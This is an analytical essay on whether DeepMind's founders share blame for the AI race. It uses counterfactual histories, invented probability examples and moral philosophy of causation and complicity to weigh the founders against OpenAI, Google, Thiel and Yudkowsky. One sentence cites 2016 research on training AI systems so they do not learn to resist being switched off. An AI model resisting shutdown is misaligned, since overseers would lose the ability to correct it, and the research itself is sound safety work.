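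In July 2017 Musk sent his colleagues at OpenAI a *New York Times* article about China's plan and suggested that it might be another reason to change course. They were already discussing whether to stop relying on a non-profit. AlphaGo may therefore have indirectly pushed OpenAI towards a more commercial structure, if it hastened China's plan, though the cost of computing power mattered much more.

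### Companies founded by former staff

Former DeepMind employees have also started competitors. Suleyman co-founded Inflection AI in 2022 with Hoffman and Karén Simonyan, a former DeepMind researcher. Two years later Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the staff, and reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, probably the same amount Google had paid for DeepMind. Arthur Mensch left DeepMind to co-found the French company Mistral AI in 2023, and Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on AlphaGo, co-founded Reflection AI in 2024. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, has since left to start Ineffable Intelligence in London.

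These companies show that DeepMind trained people who could lead a laboratory and whom investors trusted. They are poor evidence that DeepMind started the race, because all of them appeared at least six years after OpenAI, and most raised their money after ChatGPT had shown how valuable AI could be. Without DeepMind, many of the same people would probably have worked at Google Brain, Facebook or a university, and some would have founded companies from there, as Mensch's two co-founders did from Facebook's laboratory.

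DeepMind gave ambitious researchers a reason to stay in London, and some of them later founded companies there or in Paris. Without it, more of them would have moved to California, so the race might have had about as many good researchers but fewer European competitors.

### Three alternative histories

If nobody had founded DeepMind, Google would still have had Brain, Hinton and the transformer. Facebook and Baidu would still have wanted AI laboratories. Hassabis would not have frightened Musk over lunch, but Musk could have learned to fear AI in other ways. In August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and said that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman praised the same book on his blog in February 2015, three months before he proposed OpenAI. Altman has also said that Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

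An organisation like OpenAI could quite possibly have been founded without DeepMind. Its founders would have found it harder to justify the urgency, though, because the leading laboratory would have been known for image and speech recognition. Altman might have waited, or Musk might have given his money to safety research. A rival AGI laboratory seems more likely to have appeared in the late 2010s, when language models began to improve quickly, than in 2015.

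If DeepMind had stayed independent, Musk and Tallinn would have kept their shares, and Musk would have had less reason to pay for a competitor. Altman would still have worried about Google. DeepMind would have had fewer computers, so AlphaGo might have come later or played worse, and OpenAI's leaders would have had less to fear. But like OpenAI and Anthropic, an independent DeepMind would probably have taken billions from a technology giant, and that deal could have alarmed people much as the sale did, perhaps only three or four years later.

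If Musk had bought DeepMind, OpenAI would have lost its most important early donor before it began. Altman would still have been ambitious and worried about Google, and he might have found other money. DeepMind's researchers could also have come to fear Musk's control, as Sutskever and Brockman did at OpenAI, and some might have left to start a rival. Tesla came close to running out of money while struggling to produce the Model 3, so Musk might have had to cut DeepMind's budget or sell the company.

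McCluskey finds it strange to read Musk's old warnings about big corporations controlling AI, now that Musk has merged his own AI company into a trillion-dollar conglomerate. The merger makes it harder to believe that DeepMind would have stayed out of a big corporation under Musk. It might have become part of one later.

Pethokoukis (2026), in *FP! Week In Review #41*, asked Mallaby whether it mattered that Google owned DeepMind, rather than Meta (Facebook's parent company) or Musk. Mallaby said it "matters a bit". He prefers Google to Meta because Google's search business was so profitable that its leaders worried more about keeping the public and regulators on their side than about making more money. That is a fair reason to expect more caution from Google in ordinary times, but a much weaker one once a rival threatens the search business, as OpenAI did after 2022.

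### How much of the chance was DeepMind's

An invented example shows how these alternatives affect DeepMind's share of the responsibility. Suppose that, as things went, there was a 60 per cent chance of a rival AGI laboratory by the end of 2016. Suppose the chance would have been 40 per cent if DeepMind had stayed independent and 15 per cent if nobody had founded it. To find how much of the chance a decision accounts for, subtract the chance without that decision from the actual chance, and divide the result by the actual chance:

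Founding: (60 − 15) / 60 = 75 per cent

Sale: (60 − 40) / 60 = 33 per cent

These figures add up to 108 per cent because they overlap. The sale could not have happened without the founding, so the founding's 45 percentage points include the 20 that the sale added. It would therefore be a mistake to assign three-quarters of the responsibility to the founding and look for someone to take the remaining quarter.

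The result also depends heavily on a number that nobody knows. If the chance without DeepMind was 45 per cent instead of 15, the founding's share falls from 75 per cent to 25:

(60 − 45) / 60 = 25 per cent

The figure should be near 45 if Musk and Altman would have been almost as worried about Google Brain as they were about DeepMind, and near 15 if it took a visible AGI project to alarm them. The evidence doesn't settle which is true, but Altman's emails about Google and his reading of Bostrom suggest that 15 is too low.

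If the higher figure is right, a rival would have been slightly less likely with an independent DeepMind, at 40 per cent, than with no DeepMind at all, perhaps because an independent DeepMind would have kept Musk and some worried researchers occupied. Founding DeepMind would then have been harmless by itself, and all the added chance of a rival would have come from the sale.

### Whether a race was inevitable

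Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. He told Pethokoukis that the one-laboratory plan made some sense in 2010, when AI barely worked and its strongest believers could all fit into a single conference in San Francisco. He said that once AI began to work, there would be several attempts to build it because people are "tribal and disputatious and jealous". This is a good reason to expect competitors eventually, but not specifically by 2015.

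He also said that individuals had a lot of freedom until 2022, when ChatGPT forced everyone to compete. His example was Hassabis's decision to spend four years on protein folding. If that is right, Musk and Altman were also free not to start OpenAI, the company that released ChatGPT. A race that began with their decision may have been likely, but it was not inevitable at the time.

Luck also played a part in the release of ChatGPT. According to McCluskey, who takes the story from Mallaby's book, OpenAI released it rather hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded, was about to release a similar product. Anthropic did have such a product, so the public would probably have got a good chatbot from someone fairly soon. By 2022 the race had enough competitors to speed up without any new push from DeepMind.

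McCluskey doubts that the race was inevitable. He particularly objects to a passage in Mallaby's book which states that competition between the United States and China made it almost impossible to stop American companies from competing with each other. He is unsure whether this is Mallaby's opinion or Hassabis's. He thinks most of the book suggests that Altman and Musk started the race for reasons unrelated to China, and he suspects that China is mainly an excuse. The early emails support him, because Altman named Google when he proposed OpenAI, and Musk mentioned China's plan two years later, when OpenAI already existed.

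He also argues, less convincingly, that nuclear non-proliferation treaties show that countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China are today can still cooperate. The main treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, limited how many countries had nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union kept adding to its stockpile until the mid-1980s. Governments also negotiated it after they had seen what the bomb could do, whereas in 2015 few officials thought AGI was worth discussing. On the other hand, OpenAI, Google and Facebook were all American, so the United States could have restrained them with ordinary laws, without a treaty.

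Mallaby now wants a non-proliferation deal with China. He told Ferriss (2026), in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, that AI leaders he met there in March raised safety without being asked, although former American officials had told him to expect no interest in it. He thinks both governments would like to keep dangerous AI away from criminals and terrorists, but he expects both countries to keep powerful AI themselves. The deal would not stop the two countries from racing, so his hopes for it are compatible with his belief that a race was coming.

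When Pethokoukis objected that North Korea had built a bomb despite the treaty, Mallaby replied that about twenty years of delay was better than nothing. The same reasoning applies to DeepMind, because even a race that is almost certain to happen eventually can do more harm if it starts early.

We can show this with the invented example, keeping the 15 per cent chance of a rival by 2016 without DeepMind. We also assume that in each later year, if there is still no rival, there is a 20 per cent chance that one appears, whatever DeepMind did.

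| History | Chance of a rival by the end of 2016 | Chance of a rival by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| As things went | 60% | 96% |
| DeepMind stays independent | 40% | 94% |
| No DeepMind | 15% | 91% |

On these numbers, founding DeepMind brought a rival forward by more than two years on average. This is easy to miss looking back from 2026, because by the end of that year a rival is very likely in every history, and the founding accounts for only about 5 per cent of the chance. The difference would be longer if the yearly chance of a rival after 2016 were lower. The rise of language models would make it shorter, because it gave companies a reason to compete that had little to do with DeepMind.

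Whether two more years would have made AI safer depends on what people would have done with them. Safety researchers could have learned more before companies began to hurry, but they would have had less advanced systems to study. Legg raised this objection in 2011 to putting safety work first.

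## How much blame, for which act, and whose

DeepMind's founders may have made a rival laboratory more likely, but nobody forced Altman to propose OpenAI or Musk to pay for it. Both men were powerful and well informed. Whether DeepMind's founders deserve any blame for OpenAI depends first on whether people can be blamed for contributing to a decision that others made freely and knowingly.

### When someone else's choice comes in between

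Hart and Honoré gave the best-known reason to think that it cannot. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), they argued that a later act by someone else normally relieves the first person of responsibility, provided that the act is "free, deliberate, and informed" and the two people are not working together. In 2007 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, relied on this rule in the case of a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for a user who injected himself and died. The judges decided the supplier had not caused the death, because the user had made his own informed decision.

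If the same rule applies to DeepMind, its founders bear no blame for OpenAI, because Altman and Musk were under no pressure, planned for months and knew a good deal about AI. Most people also seem to think about causes in roughly this way. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers found support in experimental psychology for Hart and Honoré's claim that people pick out free choices and abnormal events as causes. That may be why "Musk and Altman started OpenAI" sounds natural and "Hassabis started OpenAI" sounds odd. But this habit of picking out one cause doesn't show that the other contributors are innocent.

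Courts don't apply the rule consistently either. In one English case, a gunman used a girl as a shield and fired at the police, who fired back and killed her. The court held him responsible for her death, even though the officers had fired deliberately. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) points out that their conduct was voluntary enough to make them liable for negligence in a civil case. In another case, a stabbed woman refused a blood transfusion for religious reasons and died. Her refusal was free and considered, but the court still blamed her attacker.

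These cases suggest that a person who provokes someone, or sets off a response that anyone could foresee, can be responsible for what happens next. A person who supplies the means can also be responsible. Someone who hands car keys to an obviously drunk friend is partly to blame for the crash, even though the friend chose to drive.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed a more flexible test. He thought that the more predictable a person's response is, the less it separates the first act from the harm, even if the response is voluntary. He also asked how hard the first person pushed. If a slight push is enough, the character of the person who responded explains most of what happened. If it takes an enormous push to make someone do what they would never otherwise have considered, the act belongs partly to whoever pushed.

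By this test, Altman's decision was mostly his own. He saw Google's lead from the outside, as thousands of other people in technology did, and hardly any of them responded by proposing a laboratory. The sale pushed Musk harder, since it ended his stake in DeepMind and gave the company to a man he had warned Hassabis about. Hassabis could have expected Musk to do something, but he could less easily have predicted that Musk would help start another AGI company. Musk's first response, in January 2015, a year after the sale, was to give $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, for research on keeping AI safe. If he had stopped there, the sale would have had a good side effect.

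The founders' intentions also matter. In *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, Blomberg (2023) imagines that Stringer wants a man dead. Stringer knows that the man murdered the partner of Omar, a violent robber who believes the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, expecting him to take revenge, and Omar freely kills the man. Blomberg argues that Stringer is as much to blame for the killing as if he had fired the gun, because he caused it in the way he intended and it expresses his ill will.

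Omar is fully to blame as well. Several people can each be fully to blame for the same outcome, so OpenAI's founders can deserve a great deal of blame without DeepMind's deserving any less. Michael Zimmerman similarly denied, in *Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility* (1985), that a later person's free choice reduces an earlier person's responsibility just by coming in between.

DeepMind's founders were not in Stringer's position, because they wanted no competitors. Blomberg thinks it plausible that a reckless or negligent person can also bear some, but not full, blame for someone else's free wrongdoing. At most, one could fairly say that the founders bear this partial blame for OpenAI, because they should have seen the risk of a rival and did too little about it.

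A British case suggests a further limit on blame. A man with no licence or insurance was driving carefully when another driver, exhausted and high on heroin, swerved into him and died. The Supreme Court decided that the unlicensed man had not caused the death in the legal sense, because there was nothing wrong with how he was driving. *Novus Actus and Beyond* draws from this the general principle that people should answer only for the kinds of harm that made their conduct wrong in the first place.

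In DeepMind's case, the principle separates two complaints that critics often treat as one. If selling to Google was wrong because the safety conditions were weak, the founders are responsible for what Google later did with their technology, including its military contract. They are responsible for OpenAI only if the danger of provoking a rival was itself a reason not to sell, and it became one when Musk called Hassabis in late 2013.

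### The defence that someone else would have done it

Even if blame can pass through other people's choices, the founders can reply that their own choice made no difference. Jonathan Glover examined this defence in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. A week later the bandits feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say he has harmed no one, but the villagers go just as hungry.

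Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the total harm. The safety research time lost to a race is a harm of this kind. If ten developers each bring AGI forward by two months, each can truthfully say that two months makes little difference, but together they have taken twenty months from safety researchers. DeepMind's founders therefore can't excuse themselves by pointing out that many others also sped up AGI development.

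The defence is stronger when somebody else would have done the whole thing. Glover considered a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because another scientist will take it if he doesn't. If that is certain, and the replacement would work just as well, his refusal prevents no weapons. It might still do some good by encouraging others to refuse. Some people would refuse simply because they don't want to be the one who does it, but Glover found that reason hard to defend if the results are the same either way.

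But the scientist is filling a vacancy, so taking the job keeps someone else out of it. Founding DeepMind, by contrast, did nothing to prevent anyone from starting another AGI company.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a careful AGI company adds 6 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe and a careless one adds 10. If a careful founder stays out, there is a chance, *q*, that a careless founder starts a company instead. Staying out then adds 10 × *q* points on average. If the careful company would keep the careless one out, founding it is the better choice whenever

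10 × *q* > 6

or whenever *q* is above 60 per cent. If the careful company does not keep the careless one out, though, founding it adds its 6 points on top of whatever the other company adds, however likely that other company is. So it was not enough for DeepMind's founders to believe that someone else would try to build AGI. They also needed good reason to think that going first would stop the others or make them more careful, and nobody had promised them either.

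The defence works better for the sale. Google was going to pursue AI with or without DeepMind, and DeepMind's researchers would probably have ended up at a large company anyway, so the founders can say that they only chose which one.

It is also doubtful that fear of a careless competitor motivated Hassabis. According to McDowell, he told his Stanford audience that he had always planned to spend his life on AI and would have found a way to do so "in academia or wherever" if the company had failed. *Book Review* quotes an exchange from Mallaby's biography in which Hinton predicted that governments would use AI to terrorise people, and Bostrom asked why he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". An excuse can be valid even if it wasn't someone's real reason, but someone who would have gone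 ahead anyway had little incentive to check whether it was true.

### Complicity

A person can also share responsibility for a wrong by joining in, whether or not it would have happened without them. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz used the 1945 bombing of Dresden as an example. So many aircraft took part that no single crew made a noticeable difference to the firestorm. Kutz still held each crew member accountable, because they had intentionally done their part in a shared plan to destroy the city.

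This argument applies to what DeepMind's founders did inside Google. After the 2023 merger, Hassabis ran the unit that builds Google's models, so he took part in Google's side of the race on purpose. He is accountable for that even if Google would have raced without him. The argument doesn't make the founders accountable for OpenAI, because rivals have no shared plan and each would like the other to stop.

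Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the political philosopher Robert Goodin examined degrees of complicity in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They discussed aid workers in the refugee camps that filled after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The people who had organised the killings controlled many of the camps and took some of the aid. The aid workers did not share the killers' aims but knew they were helping them.

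Lepora and Goodin judged an accomplice's blame by multiplying three factors: how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the accomplice is for helping, and how much the help contributes. A very low value for any one of them makes the blame small. They then added blame if the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A contribution counts if the wrong could have come about in a way that depended on it, even if the contribution wasn't decisive.

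DeepMind's founders knowingly contributed a great deal to Google's AI. They contributed to OpenAI mostly by alarming its founders and publishing research it could use, and they did not want to help it. So on this measure they are much more complicit in Google's actions than in OpenAI's.

Lepora and Goodin also thought that complicity can be the right choice on balance. An aid worker who leaves the camp avoids complicity, but the refugees may starve. Hassabis has a similar reason for staying at Google, if staying did enough good.

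### The founders' five acts

The table applies the four conditions of blame to each of the founders' main decisions. The judgements in the last column cover only the race and the weakening of safeguards, not DeepMind's other work.

| Act | Causal part | Control | What they knew | Better option | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding the company (2010) | Uncertain, possibly large | Full | That AGI was dangerous, but little about how rivals would respond | University research, or safety work first | Slight |
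| Taking the early money (2010 to 2013) | Small, though it brought Musk in | Limited, because few people would invest | That Thiel wanted speed | Few, apart from slower growth | Slight |
| Choosing Google (2014) | The largest, through Musk and Google's lead | Substantial | That large companies might race, and that Musk objected | Staying independent for longer, or offering a minority stake | Moderate |
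| Relying on weak conditions (2014) | Small for the race, large for later military use | Substantial until the sale closed | That Google would own the company they were relying on to enforce them | A special share or a trust | Moderate |
| Staying on after the conditions failed | Growing after 2022 | Full, at a personal cost | That Google had refused to give up control | Resigning, or objecting in public | Slight at first, then moderate |

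Founding DeepMind may have done more than any other act to cause the race, but the founders had the best excuse. In 2010 they could not have known that their company would succeed where others with the same aim had failed, or that anyone would be frightened enough to copy it. Their plan for a single laboratory was naive, but they were trying to avoid a race.

Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Thiel's roughly $2 million bought half of DeepMind, a price Mallaby considered derisory, and that Hassabis had "no plan B". If Mallaby is right about the share, the founders had given an impatient investor enough of the company to push for a sale years before Google appeared. That makes it harder to excuse their failure to ask Thiel for any commitment on safety, though they were hardly in a position to bargain.

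They deserve more blame for choosing Google because they knew more and had more freedom. Mallaby also told the Council on Foreign Relations that Hassabis went to see Zuckerberg partly to hurry Google into a deal. This is a normal way to sell a company, but Hassabis was encouraging two of the world's richest companies to compete for an AGI laboratory even though he believed that a race for AGI would be dangerous.

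Mallaby defends the sale by arguing that DeepMind needed too much money to remain independent. He adds that it was a victory for Britain, because Californians ended up paying nearly a billion dollars a year for research in London. That answers people who complain that Britain lost a great company, but not those who complain about a race, because they object to how much money went into AGI, wherever it was spent.

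The founders were more careless in accepting weak safety conditions than in selling the company. They had expensive lawyers, a willing buyer and a competing offer, and they thought the technology might be the most dangerous ever made. People in that position should ask what will happen if the buyer changes its mind. If they did ask for stronger terms and Google refused, they are to blame instead for selling anyway.

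They deserve less blame for staying before April 2021 than for staying afterwards, because until then they could reasonably hope to win DeepMind more independence, and leaving would have ended the negotiations. Several people familiar with the effort told Reuters (2025) that Hassabis thought AI would be developed responsibly only if DeepMind was free of Google's profit motive. Google's spokesperson replied that DeepMind had always looked for the best structure for its goals and that this "evolves over time". If Reuters' sources are right, Hassabis stayed for more than five years after the negotiations failed, at a company he had thought unsuitable to control the technology.

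He may have changed his mind about Google, or decided that he would have more influence inside it. He also had much to lose by leaving. Jeff Dean's departure in August 2026 shows that a senior figure can leave without breaking with Google completely. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Dean's new company is a public benefit corporation, which may weigh a public purpose against profit, and that Google is investing in it and supplying its computers. DeepMind's founders had wanted something similar, but they were asking Google to release a laboratory it had already paid for, while Dean was starting a new company.

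Suleyman left in 2019, Legg stayed, and Hassabis had by far the most authority of the three, so they don't share the blame for this last act equally.

### Whether knowing better makes it worse

Two removal men are each carrying a crate of acid down a flight of stairs, and only one knows what is inside. If he swings his crate about and drops it, he is much more to blame than the other man would be for doing the same. If he holds it level but slips on a wet step, he is less to blame than a colleague who was swinging a crate marked "fragile" without bothering to read the label.

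Knowing about a danger raises the standard a person has to meet, but it doesn't show that they failed to meet it. DeepMind's founders were more culpable than an ignorant competitor would have been for any precaution they skipped, but less culpable for the project as a whole if their knowledge led them to take precautions that others would not have. Ignorance is a poor excuse for competitors who could easily have learned better. By 2015 anyone starting an AGI laboratory could read Bostrom's book on the subject, and several founders of such laboratories had.

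The founders met this higher standard only in part. They asked for a safety board and a military ban, which hardly any other seller would have thought to do. Suleyman was the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for a safety board, according to *Book Review*. These requests, and the years the founders spent negotiating about the danger, are good evidence that they cared about it. On Blomberg's account caring matters, because people deserve blame for the ill will or indifference that their acts express.

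But the same efforts show that the founders did not trust Google to behave well without restrictions, which makes it harder to excuse them for accepting restrictions that nobody outside Google could enforce. A parent who insists that a babysitter be able to swim because there is a pond in the garden, but goes out without checking that she can, shows real concern for the child but is also more careless than a parent who never noticed the pond.

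The founders' attempt to secure oversight reduces their fault for selling, because it shows that they were looking for a safer way to do it. It reduces their fault much less for what they did after 2021, when they knew that the attempt had failed.

### The investors and Yudkowsky

Thiel played a larger causal role than any other early investor. He could easily have said no, and he had heard the arguments about danger at a conference he paid for. But he seems to have sincerely believed that slow progress was the greater risk. If he was wrong, he is to blame for not taking the danger seriously enough, but he did not act against his own beliefs, as the founders arguably did.

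Musk's investment in DeepMind was harmless in itself and gave him a way to watch the company. He deserves more blame for what he did after losing it to Google. Tallinn deserves very little, because DeepMind would almost certainly have got by without his small, late investment. He has since questioned the strategy of funding careful laboratories. In 2023 he told the news site Semafor that having a company as focused on safety as Anthropic, in which he had also invested, was good but also meant "proliferation". That March the Future of Life Institute, which he had co-founded, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

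Yudkowsky's case is stranger, because he was among the people most frightened of AGI and yet he helped a company that wanted to build it. He could choose whether to introduce Hassabis to Thiel, and he knew more about the danger than almost anyone. But the introduction was a small act that someone else could easily have done. Glover's point about vacancies counts in Yudkowsky's favor, because Hassabis needed only one introduction.

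Altman's accusation was much broader. In a February 2023 post, reproduced by Smoking Robot, he wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", partly by getting people like Altman interested in it. He suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) compares the remark to rubbing salt in a wound.

Altman may be right that Yudkowsky's warnings attracted people to AGI. But it is odd to blame Yudkowsky for convincing readers that AGI could kill everyone if they then chose to build it. In Feinberg's terms, a warning is a very slight push towards building what it warns against, so most of the explanation must lie in the people who responded by building it. After a few years, Yudkowsky could have foreseen that some of his audience would find superintelligence more exciting than frightening. But keeping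 quiet would have had drawbacks too, since very few other people were studying the danger.

Yudkowsky's own regrets mostly concern OpenAI. In 2021 he wrote on Twitter that nothing else Musk had done could make up for the harm that launching OpenAI did to humanity's chances of survival, and that the launch had destroyed the beginnings of cooperation between developers. According to *Open AI Dangerous Technology*, he said on a podcast in early 2023 that after OpenAI's creation he had cried alone late at night, thinking, "We will not rise above". He therefore agrees with DeepMind's founders that OpenAI began the race. He is not impartial, because he had helped DeepMind and spent years arguing that only one careful project should try to build AGI.

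### Google's leaders and OpenAI's founders

After 2014, Google's leaders had more control over DeepMind than its founders did. Page accepted the safety conditions, and Pichai later opposed the plans to separate DeepMind from Google. They knew about the risks because Musk had argued with Page about them and DeepMind's founders had presented them to the safety board. They could also have given independent members real power over DeepMind without selling it, which would have been better.

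Google might reply that it had a duty to its shareholders. That is a reasonable excuse for Pichai, who is an employee, but not for Page and Brin, whose special shares have given them just over half the votes in the company for most of this period. They could have kept the promises even if every other shareholder had objected.

Google did not start the race to release chatbots, and it kept its own off the market until competition from OpenAI pushed it to release one. Its leaders are more to blame for abandoning safeguards than for starting the race. They also had an actual competitor when they sped up in 2023, an excuse that DeepMind's founders lacked in 2010.

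OpenAI's founders made their choice later than DeepMind's and knew more. DeepMind's founders could only guess whether anyone would compete with them, but OpenAI's founders knowingly set out to create a second AGI laboratory. They had also seen how hard it was to keep an AI company under control, and Musk had sat on the safety board. They could have paid for safety research, campaigned for public oversight, or used their money and influence to press Google to keep its promises, all without adding a competitor.

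Their best defence is that they honestly feared what Google would do with AGI, and later events at Google partly support that fear. A world in which one company controls AGI could be very bad even if the technology works safely. In the earlier example of a second laboratory, that fear is a sensible reason to enter the race. It is also what makes the race dangerous, and people who understand this have a duty to be especially careful once they enter.

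OpenAI's leaders don't appear to have met that duty. Willison's *26 posts tagged “sam-altman”* reproduces an email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. He wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Less competition might have been good for safety, but Altman proposed to achieve it by releasing a model sooner.

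*AI 16 AI in the UK* quotes Altman as saying in 2023 that he lost the most sleep over "the hypothetical idea that we already have done something really bad by launching ChatGPT". The post replies that he should worry more about having launched OpenAI and about its general path. That criticism is fair, because ChatGPT was one product and Anthropic had already built a similar one, while founding OpenAI committed hundreds of talented people to competing for AGI.

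OpenAI's founders deserve more blame than DeepMind's for the race itself. They had as much control, more knowledge and better alternatives, and the competition was part of what they intended. This doesn't excuse DeepMind's founders for the sale.

### The case for DeepMind's founders, and the case against them

DeepMind's defenders can point to AlphaFold. Hassabis said at Stanford that scientists had worked out the structures of roughly 150,000 proteins in about fifty years of laboratory work. DeepMind used AlphaFold to predict the structures of about 200 million and put them in a free public database. According to McDowell, Hassabis said that three million researchers in 190 countries now use AlphaFold, including some who work on diseases that drug companies neglect because the patients are poor. He called giving the results away "obviously the right thing to do" and credited Google's executives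 with agreeing immediately. He also said most specialists had expected it to take at least another ten or twenty years to solve the problem of predicting protein structures.

DeepMind also did serious safety research when few companies saw any need for it. In 2016 Laurent Orseau, a DeepMind researcher, and Stuart Armstrong, who had helped devise the race model, published a method for training AI systems so that they would not learn to resist being switched off. In 2023, according to Mallaby, Hassabis suggested to Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, that he hold an international conference on AI safety and invite China. Sunak held it at Bletchley Park that autumn. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that the conference produced no concrete result. But Britain also set up a public institute to test AI models, and a DeepMind scientist became its chief scientist.

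A founder who wanted only to win would not have done all this. Mallaby is convinced that Hassabis sincerely cares about safety, but thinks the head of one lab can do little to ensure it while the others carry on. The world may have been lucky to get Hassabis if the alternative was someone like Zuckerberg or Musk.

The founders can't claim full credit for AlphaFold and also escape blame for the race on the grounds that someone else would have started it, because someone else would probably have predicted protein structures eventually too. If bringing a medical tool forward by ten years is a great achievement, bringing a dangerous race forward by two years is a serious matter.

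AlphaFold is also a weaker argument for building AGI than it looks, because it is a specialised system. Hassabis told *The Guardian* in August 2025 that he would have preferred a slower route to AGI. That route could still have produced AlphaFold, so the benefits he is proudest of did not depend on the race.

Hassabis has been careful in recent statements about his own part in the race. At Stanford he called the conditions in which AI is arriving "not the ideal. Far from it", and said that DeepMind was an important actor but "only one actor in this space", according to McDowell. When he explained how the race came about, he did not mention his decision to sell. In July 2026 he told Axios that it was time for a more "systematic" approach to regulation (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). This is a welcome change from relying on the good character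 of whoever runs the leading laboratory, but he gave up most of his power to insist on such an approach when he sold DeepMind twelve years earlier.

His critics can therefore make a strong case without accusing him of bad faith. He believed AGI might be catastrophic and that a race would make it more so. He sold the leading AGI laboratory to one of the world's most powerful companies, though one of his investors had told him that its chief executive could not be trusted with AGI. He accepted promises that depended on the company's goodwill, and he stayed when it departed from them. At each point, he made the choice that also let him keep working on AI with the most resources.

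In *Book Review*, McCluskey attributes this to a conflict between Hassabis's ambition to make great scientific discoveries and his ambition to guide humanity safely through the arrival of superhuman machines, like the boy commander in *Ender's Game*. McCluskey reads the sale to Google as a decision to put science first, and thinks guiding the technology was "really a full-time job". The dates give this reading some support, since Hassabis's team worked on AlphaFold from 2016 to 2020, while the negotiations that might have given DeepMind an independent board were failing.
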